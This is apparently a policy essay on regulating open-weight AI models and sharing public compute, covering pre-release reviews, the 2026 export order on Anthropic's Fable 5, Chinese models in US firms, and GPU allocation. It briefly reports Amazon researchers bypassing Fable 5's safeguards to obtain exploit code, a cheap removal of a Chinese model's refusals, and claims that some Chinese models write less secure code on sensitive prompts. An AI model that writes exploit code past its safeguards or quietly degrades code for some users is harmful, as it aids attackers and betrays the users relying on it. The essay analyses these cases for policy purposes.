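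Two other replies to the critics are better. First, many of the failures that worry MacCarthy are accidents, in which a model does something its user didn't intend. An ordinary company has no reason to remove safeguards against accidents, so testing those safeguards is still useful. Second, evaluators can test for deliberate misuse by altering the model themselves first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They would then learn what a criminal could do with the weights and whether publishing them was acceptable.

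MacCarthy also thinks reviews need consequences, and wants to ban models that fail. Such a ban would be hard to enforce because people can copy the files, especially files from abroad. He hopes the United States can get China to cooperate, and argues that requiring every model to pass the same review before entering the American market would give the United States more leverage.

### The case for leaving open models free

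According to MacCarthy, open models were left out of the framework partly because of a campaign by the chip-maker NVIDIA and the Little Tech Association, a new industry group. Some officials had suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. NVIDIA's staff attended the White House meetings on the framework, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and the Secretary of Commerce the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

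MacCarthy says the campaign argues that open models increase competition. A small business can adapt one to a specialised task and run it on its own or rented computers, without depending on one of a few large providers. If the US government restricted Chinese open models, many American start-ups would lose the models their products run on. NVIDIA also has a commercial interest, since businesses that run their own models need chips, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

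Supporters also argue that open models help defenders. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, points to the company's use of GLM-5.2 when OpenAI's test agents broke into its systems. He thinks a defence that stops one attack can stop millions of others. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety researcher Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can change its defences.

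These are good arguments against a general ban on open models, which MacCarthy agrees would be a terrible idea. They are weaker against a short test before release. A start-up that builds on an open model loses little if the next version arrives 30 days late, and Z.ai chose to wait two weeks anyway. The burden would be greater for a small developer that had to pay for the tests or prove its model safe. A threshold based on a model's ability would exempt most small developers, but they would need to know the threshold, which the government has kept secret.

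## Export controls, hosting sites and bans on use

Trump's review is voluntary for developers. Ten days after ordering it, his administration used export-control law, which is binding, to cut foreigners off from two models that Anthropic was already offering. The cutoff took effect within hours because Anthropic had kept the weights on its own machines. Once a model's weights are public, a government has to find other ways to restrict it.

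### Four places to act

A model can pass from its developer to a site that offers its files for download, a cloud company that owns the chips and a firm that uses the model in its work. A government can give orders to any of them within its jurisdiction.

| Where | What a government can order | What this can stop | What it can't stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Keep the weights private, or refuse certain customers | A first release, or any use of a hosted model | Use of weights already published, or of models from abroad |
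| Hosting site | Remove the files | Easy downloads | Sharing by torrent, by hard drive or through foreign sites |
| Cloud company | Check customers, or stop offering a named model | Much of the use of very large models | Use of small models, or of foreign clouds |
| Firm that uses the model | Keep it out of certain work | Open use in products and public contracts | Use by criminals, or by firms that don't know what a product contains |

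Hugging Face is the most obvious hosting site to target with an order to remove a model. Much of the software for running models downloads the weights from there by name, so a removal would inconvenience many people. But removal wouldn't affect copies people already had, as Meta found with the leaked Llama models. Alibaba also runs a large hosting site in China, ModelScope, which an American order might not cover.

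A cloud company that offers Kimi K3 through its own API knows which model it is running and could stop offering it the same day. A company that only rents out servers knows who is paying and how many chips they are using, but it would have to inspect the customer's files to learn which model they had loaded.

American cloud policy has so far dealt with chips rather than models. The Cloud Security Act, a bipartisan House bill from June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Department of Commerce, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). On November 15 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, released a binding rule on remote access to advanced chips. BIS (2026) wants to stop companies from getting round the limits on chip shipments by renting the same chips in other countries'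 data centres. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026) explains that the rule is aimed at China. The rule doesn't stop a customer who may lawfully rent the chips from running GLM-5.3 on them.

### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before it exported either model or let any foreign national use it, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

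Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it complied by switching both models off for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Its older models stayed available.

Commerce often uses letters of this kind to tell a company privately, without first publishing a rule, that a particular export now needs a licence. It has used them to block sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The letters usually concern specific customers, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this order unprecedented. The order was also the first time the government had used export controls to limit access to an AI model.

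The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the method could make the model work as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable. According to Anthropic, the researchers had only got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The company found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration code.

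Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government hasn't published any evidence against it. If it is right, the order gave almost no protection against this technique, because an attacker could have used another public model. The order might still have protected against a more serious bypass that nobody had found yet. An official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*).

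R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only for physical things that can be tracked. Inspectors can check a machine's serial number and visit the building where it is supposed to be. An AI account has only a registration form and an internet address, which users can disguise, and an American can pass a model's answers on to a foreigner. This is a good argument against trying to separate foreign users from American ones. But the order also showed that a government willing to cut everyone off can control a hosted model extremely easily, whereas no inspector could disable every exported chip in an evening.

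On June 26, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Lutnick's letter didn't mention any change for Fable 5. The same day, OpenAI said it would limit its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

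Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to report malicious activity to the government and to work with it on procedures for these and future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Commerce may reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change.

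Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but flagged more harmless coding requests too. The company promised government testers expanded early access to future models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. Such access is only voluntary under Trump's review, so the threat of a licence had got the government much of what it wanted from Anthropic. But the shutdown also did diplomatic damage. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI.

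### Is using a model an export?

Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". This requires a "release" of the technology, and answering a prompt may not release any controlled technology. A user of Fable 5 sees the answer but not the model's weights, code or architecture.

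Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the case against Commerce. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology alone isn't a release. Its rules also exclude "object code", the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work out the human-readable source code from it. Commerce might argue that giving a foreign company access to a model amounts to handing it over, because the company could distil the model from its answers. But if object code isn't a release when source code might be reconstructed from it, it is hard to see why a model's answers should count as a release because they might be used for distillation.

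Earlier decisions also weaken the department's position. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 BIS advised companies that using software on a remote server wasn't an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. This suggests that BIS doesn't already have that power.

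Commerce has a better argument for stopping some of the models' answers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, suggests that an answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop or use something already on the control list, such as equipment for cyberattacks. That could justify stopping dangerous answers. To justify stopping all the others, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't distinguish them from the dangerous ones. The letter also named the two models rather than any kind of answer.

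Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other concerns military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia, and does not clearly justify an order that also covered Canadians.

Legion LegalTech, an American firm with employees in Canada that used Fable 5, was one company affected in this way. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. The case therefore left the legal question open and would not stop Commerce from sending another such letter.

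### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had planned a narrower control. Its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 dealt mainly with chips, but it also required licences for exporting the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The rule exempted published weights, however much compute had been used to train them. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one, since foreigners could download the better model.

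For a hosted model, the rule would have worked quite differently from the June order. A developer would often have needed a licence to put the model's weights in a foreign data centre, but foreign customers could have kept sending prompts because the weights would not have moved.

Companies would have had to comply with most of the rule from May 15, 2025. On May 13, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it, saying it would have "stifled American innovation". Thirteen months later, the department went much further than the rule had by restricting the use of Fable 5.

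Neither measure dealt with developers that want to publish their weights. American export rules generally exclude software and technology that anyone can freely obtain, so a developer could apparently escape the Diffusion Rule's control by publishing its model's weights. The government could close this gap by changing the rules. In the 1990s it treated posting encryption software on a website as an export, though that led to years of litigation over free speech.

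### Beijing's talks on its own models

Most of the largest published models come from China, so the Chinese government could restrict them before publication, which Washington can't do. In July 2026 three people told Reuters that Chinese officials had spent the previous month discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, which included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

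The talks covered both closed and open models, though the limits might apply only to future ones. Officials also discussed making it a national security offence to leak or steal AI technology, and restricting who could fund Chinese AI start-ups. They worried that Mythos could exploit flaws in Chinese software and that the United States might use it against China.

Reuters couldn't find out how the limits would work, but one possibility is a system that Chinese legal experts discussed in May. They proposed that developers of basic open-source tools should only have to file a notice, while more advanced technology would need a security review. The government would keep the most sensitive models from public release or restrict them to users in China. This is close to the tiered access that Özcan and colleagues want, except that access to some models would depend on nationality.

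The talks don't seem to have led to any public restriction so far. Moonshot and Z.ai have since published the weights of new, more capable models. In the foreword to a November 20 report, the chairmen of two House committees wrote only that Beijing had "reportedly considered" restricting access to its best models.

A Chinese restriction would affect foreign users more slowly than the American order did. Fable's customers lost the model in an evening, while a company running a downloaded Qwen model could keep using it indefinitely. The company would stop getting new versions, which might matter a great deal after a year or two.

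### The House investigation

That report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, came from the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China. They began investigating American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models in April and chose three companies as examples. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives details of what they found:

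| Company | Chinese models | Use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Airbnb | Customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen, on servers in the United States | About 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summaries of about 250,000 support cases and calls a day |
| DoorDash | 25 model families, each costing at least $5,000 to run | Various, including one model built into a larger system |
| Anysphere | A base model from Moonshot | The starting point for Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor |

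Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely companies use such models. Anysphere sold Composer 2 under its own name, and the public learned what it was built on only after an independent developer worked it out. The news site Bot Mutiny read about 20 of the report's 50 pages and found no allegation in them that any of the three companies had broken the law.

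The chairmen worry most about dependence. They compare the models with network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think AI could be worse, because a company can rename a model and build it into other products, where it is harder to find than network equipment.

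The comparison is weaker on replacing the models. DoorDash said it could replace them in most of its uses almost immediately, and that only the model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. Replacing a model also doesn't require engineers to work on equipment on masts. The committees acknowledged that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China.

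Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that independent researchers found some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. In July, Senator Cotton's office had made a broader claim in a letter to the Commerce Department, that Chinese models write worse code "when the user is American". The letter also said that large defence contractors use Cursor to write software for the military. If the researchers' finding is right, the problem probably wouldn't affect most of Airbnb's customer support, but code for the military is much more likely to touch on sensitive subjects.

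The committees also cite an estimate that someone had cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent for $4,400. They refer to public reports that the tool behind the South Korean bank breaches ran on a DeepSeek model. Even if those reports are true, they don't show that the breaches depended on published weights, because DeepSeek also sells hosted access. DeepSeek could have closed the hackers' account if they used that service, but only the cloud company could have cut them off if they ran their own copy on rented chips.

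### Procurement and an American alternative

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the report's 12 recommendations. The most restrictive would keep Chinese-developed models out of sensitive functions in critical infrastructure and out of federal contract work, with a narrow waiver process for the federal ban. To make such rules enforceable, the chairmen want a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. They also want the government to test Chinese models systematically.

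Export law would be little help here, because nothing leaves the United States when an American company downloads Qwen. Z.ai has been on a Commerce Department export blacklist, but that limits what Americans may send the company, not what they may download from it. An emergency order does let the government restrict information technology from foreign adversaries. *Harvard Law Review* describes that order as a poor basis for controlling Fable, partly because it was designed for imports. For the same reason, it might be a better basis for restricting Chinese models.

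The chairmen also want a national effort to develop American open-weight models. The top American one placed tenth, behind six Chinese models, in the latest independent ranking the committees reviewed. Companies choose the Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and good enough, and a ban alone wouldn't give those companies a comparable alternative.

Others in Washington had already taken up this idea. In early September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). Later that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the United States needed more open-source models to compete with China (Revell, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*, 2026). The bill doesn't appear to have become law,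 and in November the chairmen were still asking for a national initiative.

A House bill from July would authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The government could use this power on a hosted model as quickly as it stopped Fable 5, but with GLM-5.3 it could only order American companies to stop hosting or using the model.

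### Can a ban on published weights work?

Such orders can affect many users of a published model, because those users depend on companies that obey the law. Opponents can argue that the orders are bound to fail, since no government can delete every copy and anyone who has a copy can use it, but most people use K3 through a host because it needs so many chips. If Congress banned K3, American hosts would have to remove it, and their ordinary customers would move to something else. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere all gave documents to the committees when asked, and would be unlikely to build their products around an illegal model. The old encryption controls also had their greatest effect on big companies.

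Criminals could get around a ban, because GLM-5.3 is cheap to run on rented chips and a gang could use a foreign cloud or lie about who it was. As a measure against hacking, a general ban could easily do more harm than good, since it would take the model away from a hospital's security team but not from the hospital's attackers.

A ban makes more sense when the danger comes from law-abiding use. If a defence contractor's coding tool writes insecure software, the contractor and the toolmaker are both companies that the government can find and punish. For this purpose, it doesn't matter that people abroad still have the weights. But the contractor has to know which model the tool is built on. Anysphere's customers couldn't have told from the name Composer 2 that it began as a Moonshot model, and technical methods for tracing a model's origins are unreliable. The government would mostly have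 to rely on suppliers' declarations and penalties for false ones.

The cost of a ban also depends on how many companies it covers. If it covered everyone, many start-ups would struggle to pay for closed models. A rule limited to federal contracts would still let Airbnb use Qwen to answer its guests, but would cover the military software that worries Cotton. Such a rule would do nothing about criminals, but the government could enforce it more plausibly than the other bans under discussion.

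## Scarce computing power and ways of sharing it

A government can decide who uses a computer it owns, even though it can't recall published weights. Garrido-Merchán points out that compute is easy to meter and deny. Unlike a download, an hour on a chip can go to only one researcher, so somebody has to choose who gets it, even if the rule is first come, first served.

### What researchers need chips for

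The amount of compute a researcher needs depends mostly on the kind of work. A small open model can run on a laptop, but Kimi K3 needs about 16 data-centre GPUs. Fine-tuning can also take little compute. One team used 40 GPU-hours to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

Researchers who study a model's internals run it while recording or changing the numbers that pass between its layers. Providers of closed models generally don't allow this, so the researchers need the weights and enough chips to hold them. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a report on a US workshop, describes the computing needs of David Bau's laboratory at Northeastern University. Researchers there test new methods on their own workstations, which have about one GPU each. They then move to a few shared university servers with eight A100 chips each, and for the biggest experiments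 they use outside clusters with dozens of such servers. Those who study very large models often start with a closed one through an API, then repeat the work on open models so that others can reproduce it.

Training from scratch takes the most compute, but some universities can train small models. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) timed a few steps of training for several models and calculated how long the full runs would take. One was Pythia-1B, a research model with a billion parameters, whose developers had trained it on 64 GPUs in three days. With better settings, four A100 GPUs could train it in 18 days, using 72 GPU-days instead of 192. The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia would take 77 days on eight A100s, and it wouldn't fit on a single GPU of any type they tried.

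Khandelwal and colleagues also asked 50 academics what they used their GPUs for. Between 70 and 80 per cent fine-tuned models, ran them or trained small ones, and 57 per cent analysed models. Only 17 per cent pre-trained language models or similar systems, all with fewer than a billion parameters.

### Who lacks compute

For *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), Hao, Huang and colleagues surveyed 229 lead authors about 312 papers on large, general-purpose models and reviewed 5,889 papers accepted by leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs, but the mean was 46 because a few used far more. Published figures are often too low. Where they had both the paper's figure and the author's, 46 per cent of authors had used more GPUs than they had reported in the paper, sometimes for experiments they left out.

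Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics from 35 institutions in April 2024, with similar results. A typical researcher could use four GPUs for days at a time, and 85 per cent had no budget for cloud computing. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their university's cluster at three out of five or lower, and one reported waits of up to two or three days for a GPU. Access varied widely between institutions. A professor at an American liberal arts college had four consumer GPUs in a desktop computer, while a Swiss respondent was expecting a national project to provide 10,000 H100s.

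Both surveys recruited people partly through social media, so they may have attracted researchers who were already unhappy with their access to compute. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites a 2023 survey in which most academics did not feel that compute was their main constraint. These findings don't necessarily conflict, since researchers with few GPUs tend to choose questions they can answer with them.

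Universities have almost stopped building the most prominent models. According to *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), teams consisting only of company researchers trained about 81 per cent of large models in 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a different list, of 95 notable models from 2025. Companies produced 87, companies and universities together produced five, and universities alone produced one. Yet academics still write most of the papers. Hao and colleagues counted 4,851 papers with a senior author at a university and 1,425 with one at a company. Much academic research is therefore about models that somebody else made.

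Access is also unequal among universities. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that researchers at America's most research-intensive universities made up 71 per cent of the users of shared national systems between 2014 and 2023, and used about three quarters of the computing time. Students and teachers often have the lowest priority. In *Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (2025), one expert says students want to do interesting things but "we just don't have the GPU access", because even universities with large computers use them mainly for research.

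The differences between countries are larger still. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, divided the world into three groups. "Compute North" countries host cloud chips suitable for training AI, "Compute South" countries host chips better suited to running finished models, and "Compute Desert" countries host no AI chips in public clouds at all. The same three Oxford researchers published a larger count in 2025, covering nine cloud companies from the United States, China and Europe. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* gives the results:

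| What they counted | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Cloud regions (clusters of linked data centres) | 225 |
| Regions with AI chips | 132 |
| Countries hosting those regions | 33 |
| Countries with chips suitable for training | 24 |
| Countries with chips suitable only for running models | 9 |

Brazil was the only host country in South America, and South Africa was the only one in Africa. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* puts the number of host countries at 32 instead of 33, and reports that more than 150 countries have virtually no access to the computing power needed for training.

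Counts like this show where the chips are but not how many there are, as OECD's *The geography of AI compute* explains of its own, similar method. A country with one small site counts as a host, just as the United States does. The counts also leave out government supercomputers and small local cloud companies. The World Bank found that high-income countries had 97 per cent of the capacity of the world's top 500 supercomputers in June 2025, though these include machines used for work other than AI.

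*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that people can rent time on machines they don't own, so a scientist in Kenya could use a data centre in Ireland. But the scientist would still have to pay, and a foreign government could cut off access. A new US rule on remote access to chips is meant to cut off China in this way.

### Ways to share a public stock

Once a government has paid for compute, it can distribute it in several ways:

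| Method | How it works | Whom it favours | What it costs to run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expert review | A committee ranks the applications | Experienced teams with time to write good ones | A lot of work for reviewers and applicants |
| First come, first served | The operator grants each eligible request until the hours run out | People who hear about it early and can apply quickly | Very little |
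| Lottery | The operator draws winners from the eligible applications | Newcomers, compared with expert review | Very little, though weaker projects sometimes win |
| Reserved shares | The operator sets hours aside for a field or for new applicants | The chosen group | Some administration, and idle chips if the group doesn't use its share |
| Subsidised prices | Users pay part of the cost | Teams that already have money | The subsidy and a billing system |
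| Vouchers | The government pays for credit with a cloud company or model provider | Teams whose work fits commercial services | No building, but a higher price per hour |

In *FAIR-Compute*, Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026) studied how Britain shares its research computers. They interviewed people from seven organisations and surveyed ten others who mostly run or fund such systems, and found no agreement on what "fair" meant. Some wanted to reward scientific merit, while others wanted equal access, shares in proportion to what each institution had paid, or priority for national goals. An operator who chooses a method of sharing favours some of these aims over others, even without intending to.

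Expert review is the usual way to allocate large amounts of compute, because a mistake wastes a lot of it. But Zachariadis and colleagues found that reviewing held British facilities back more than hardware did. Operators said a review could take 60 to 100 hours of staff time, and some applicants waited months for a decision. DiRAC, a service for physicists and astronomers, assesses about 67 applications per round and judges the science separately from the request for computer time.

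Applying also takes time and effort. Allen and Taufer point out that richer universities can give researchers help with proposals and time off from teaching. These researchers are then more likely to win an award, which helps them win again. Short deadlines can add to this advantage. When the US Department of Energy offered $293 million for AI in science in March 2026, the first applications were due about six weeks later, which suited teams that were already working together.

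Expert review of a small request could easily cost more than the compute, since forty GPU-hours at $2 an hour are worth about $80. EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body, therefore gives newcomers small amounts on a first-come, first-served basis. In *Playground Access*, it promises a decision within two working days, after checking that the applicant is eligible and the project is technically feasible. A lottery would work much the same way but wouldn't reward people for applying in the first hour. It would need a limit of one entry per team, or large groups would split up to get more tickets.

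An operator also has to decide whose job runs next, because people with approved projects still have to queue. Zachariadis and colleagues simulated a busy cluster under different rules:

| Rule for the queue | Average wait | Total time compared with running time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First come, first served | 113 minutes | 4.1 times as long |
| Priority by job size | 81 minutes | 1.9 times as long |
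| A tuned mix of priorities | 83 minutes | 2.1 times as long |

Serving jobs strictly in order did worst, though it kept slightly more of the machine busy. The choice of rule matters when computing power is scarce, but it made almost no difference when the researchers used real records from an American cluster that was only about a quarter full.

Reserving a share of computing time protects people who would lose an open competition for it, but the reserved chips may sit idle. DiRAC addresses this by making unused hours expire every quarter. Some universities reserve a share for the people who bought the hardware. On the University of South Carolina's cluster, described in *Hyperion* (2026), researchers who buy machines get cheap space and power for them, and in return anyone at the university can use the machines for free when they are idle.

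Subsidised prices let a researcher who badly needs computing hours buy them without persuading a committee. But most of the academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey had no cloud budget, so a 50 per cent discount wouldn't help them.

Vouchers get researchers started quickly because the cloud company already has the chips, but they are expensive. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that a server with eight A100s cost less than $200,000 to own but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. If the server runs constantly, renting comes to about $1.86 per GPU-hour and owning to at most 57 cents. A university may also have to pay for electricity, cooling and staff, so the real gap is probably smaller. A voucher for a company's API is enough for a researcher who only needs a model's answers, but not for one who wants to study the model's internals.

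*The Future of Artificial Intelligence and the Mathematical and Physical Sciences (AI+MPS)* (2025) calls commercial clouds "prohibitively expensive" for leading research and suggests including compute in research grants. This would make it less likely that a team gets funding for a project but not the computer time it needs.

### A thousand GPUs for a year

Suppose that a government buys 1,000 GPUs and keeps them busy 90 per cent of the time:

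1,000 GPUs × 8,760 hours in a year × 0.9 = 7.9 million GPU-hours

Now suppose that 900 teams want to use them, about as many as an American pilot programme supported in its first two and a half years. An equal share is 8,760 GPU-hours, or one GPU each all year. Some familiar jobs would use very different amounts of the stock:

| Job | GPU-hours | Equal team shares | Part of the year's stock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
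| One fine-tuning run on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 | 40 | 0.005 | 0.0005% |
| Training Pythia-1B on four A100s | 1,728 | 0.2 | 0.02% |
| Running Kimi K3 on 16 GPUs for 30 days | 11,520 | 1.3 | 0.15% |
| Training the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia on eight A100s | 14,784 | 1.7 | 0.19% |
| Training the largest Olmo 3 | 1.4 million | 160 | 18% |
| Main training runs for Apertus 1.5 | 2 million | 228 | 25% |
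| Training DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 million | 320 | 35% |

These GPU-hours aren't exactly equivalent, because the jobs used different chips. For instance, four H100s would train Pythia-1B in eight days, less than half the time four A100s would need.

One GPU all year would suit a student who fine-tunes small models, but it could never load K3. A team that can use the same GPU hours in bursts could run 16 GPUs for nearly 23 days, or four GPUs, the median in Hao and colleagues' survey, for three months. Dividing GPU hours equally is therefore much more useful than dividing the GPUs themselves equally.

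A run the size of DeepSeek-V3's would occupy the whole machine for about 130 days. If the other teams shared what was left, each would have 5,650 GPU-hours instead of 8,760. Even that figure is optimistic, because DeepSeek's reported 2.8 million GPU-hours leave out earlier experiments, and companies like MiniMax have used more compute on experiments than on their final runs. A public project that also used more on experiments than on its final run would take over 70 per cent of the stock.

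The 900 teams might still gain from one big run if it produced a model they could all study, especially if they also got the training data and the weights saved at different stages of training. But such models already exist, including Olmo 3 and Apertus, so another would have to offer something new, such as better coverage of a neglected language, to be worth 320 teams' yearly shares.

The 90 per cent figure could also be misleading, because a machine with 90 per cent of its chips reserved may have far fewer doing useful work, a distinction drawn by Zachariadis and colleagues. Most operators charge for reserved time, and researchers tend to ask for more than they need because the system will stop a job that runs over.

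### The case for public compute

The argument for paying for a machine like this goes roughly as follows:

1. Some research that would benefit the public needs more compute than researchers can afford.
2. Companies with enough compute won't do all of that research, or won't publish it.
3. A government can buy compute and get it to researchers who will use it well.
4. The research is worth more than whatever else the government could do with the money.
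5. So governments should pay for shared compute.

Many researchers want more compute, but it is harder to show how much good research the shortage prevents. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from leading language-technology conferences. Among the papers from 2020 to 2023 that gave enough detail, the fifth with the most powerful hardware had 84 to 90 per cent of the total computing capability but only 27 to 32 per cent of the citations. Ten times as much capability was associated with a rise of just 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking among papers on the same topic from the same year.

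This is decent evidence against giving a few teams enormous machines in the hope of more influential papers. It is weaker evidence that researchers have enough compute, because a study of published papers can't include projects that people never tried. Khandelwal and colleagues give an example of the kind of research that may be missing. CLIP, a 2021 model that connects images with text, worked very well, and people credited its developers' training formula. About three years later, more careful experiments showed that the formula mattered less than people had thought. Such experiments require training comparable models several times, changing one thing at a time, and many university groups don't attempt them because of the expense.

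Companies could do this work, but they have less and less reason to publish it. Stanford HAI found that the developers of 80 of the 95 notable models from 2025 had not released the training code. A company also has little to gain from publishing tests of how easily someone can remove its model's safeguards.

Supercomputers usually give users direct access to the hardware and require knowledge of specialised programming tools, which makes them hard for non-experts to use, according to *AI Factories* (2025). Zachariadis and colleagues found the barriers highest for young researchers without an established supervisor and for fields like biology and the social sciences, which have less experience with large computers. Without money for support staff, the universities that already use supercomputers will probably be the main users of any new one.

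Published estimates of the return on public supercomputers are high. An evaluation of British research computers for the funding agency EPSRC found benefits of 6.5 to 19.5 times the cost over ten years, and one of the Met Office's weather computers found benefits of 9 times the cost. But the two evaluations used different methods, and neither covered computers used mainly for AI. Zachariadis and colleagues also note that it is impossible to tell from current records whether a research computer's time goes to productive work. The estimates suggest that public compute is a reasonable investment, but they give little indication of how a 1,000-GPU AI machine would compare with, say, hiring more scientists.

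### Four objections

Some critics object that much of the money would go back to the companies that already dominate AI. A government that wants AI chips will probably buy them from Nvidia, whose chips provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the leading AI chips. Building the data centre at home doesn't necessarily help. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* examined 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 48 per cent of them, measured by investment. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* concludes that the "sovereign" products that Nvidia and the big cloud companies sell to governments often change how a country depends on them without ending that dependence.

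This objection is right about the chip market, and a government is unlikely to weaken Nvidia by buying its chips. If the aim is to support research, who decides how the chips are used matters more than who makes them. A publicly owned machine can run experiments that no company would pay for. The objection applies more strongly to vouchers, because the cloud company gets the money and keeps the chips.

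Hardware also ages quickly. World AI compute has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, a machine that was never upgraded would have about 1/36 of its original share of world compute after three years (3.3³ ≈ 36). 1,000 H100s are already less than 0.01% of the latest world total of 17.1 million H100 equivalents, so a public machine of that size could not keep up with the leading companies, even for a year.

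Old chips are still useful for ordinary research. South Carolina's university bought its first eight A100s in October 2020, and Chen and colleagues found that A100s were still the most common chips in language-technology papers five years later. Electricity eventually becomes the bigger problem. It accounts for about £2 million of DiRAC's £5.5 million yearly operating budget, and the university has retired inefficient machines to free up power for newer ones. A government can reduce the problem by buying some chips every year or two instead of all at once.

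Cheap open models may be enough for most researchers. Hao and colleagues found that Meta's open-weight Llama models were the most used in research, and few of the academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey did any pre-training. Researchers still need chips to run and alter open models, so the availability of these models is a better argument against spending most of a public budget on training one large model than against building a large public machine. It is also a good reason to give many teams a few thousand GPU-hours each, because they can do a lot with models that somebody else has already trained.

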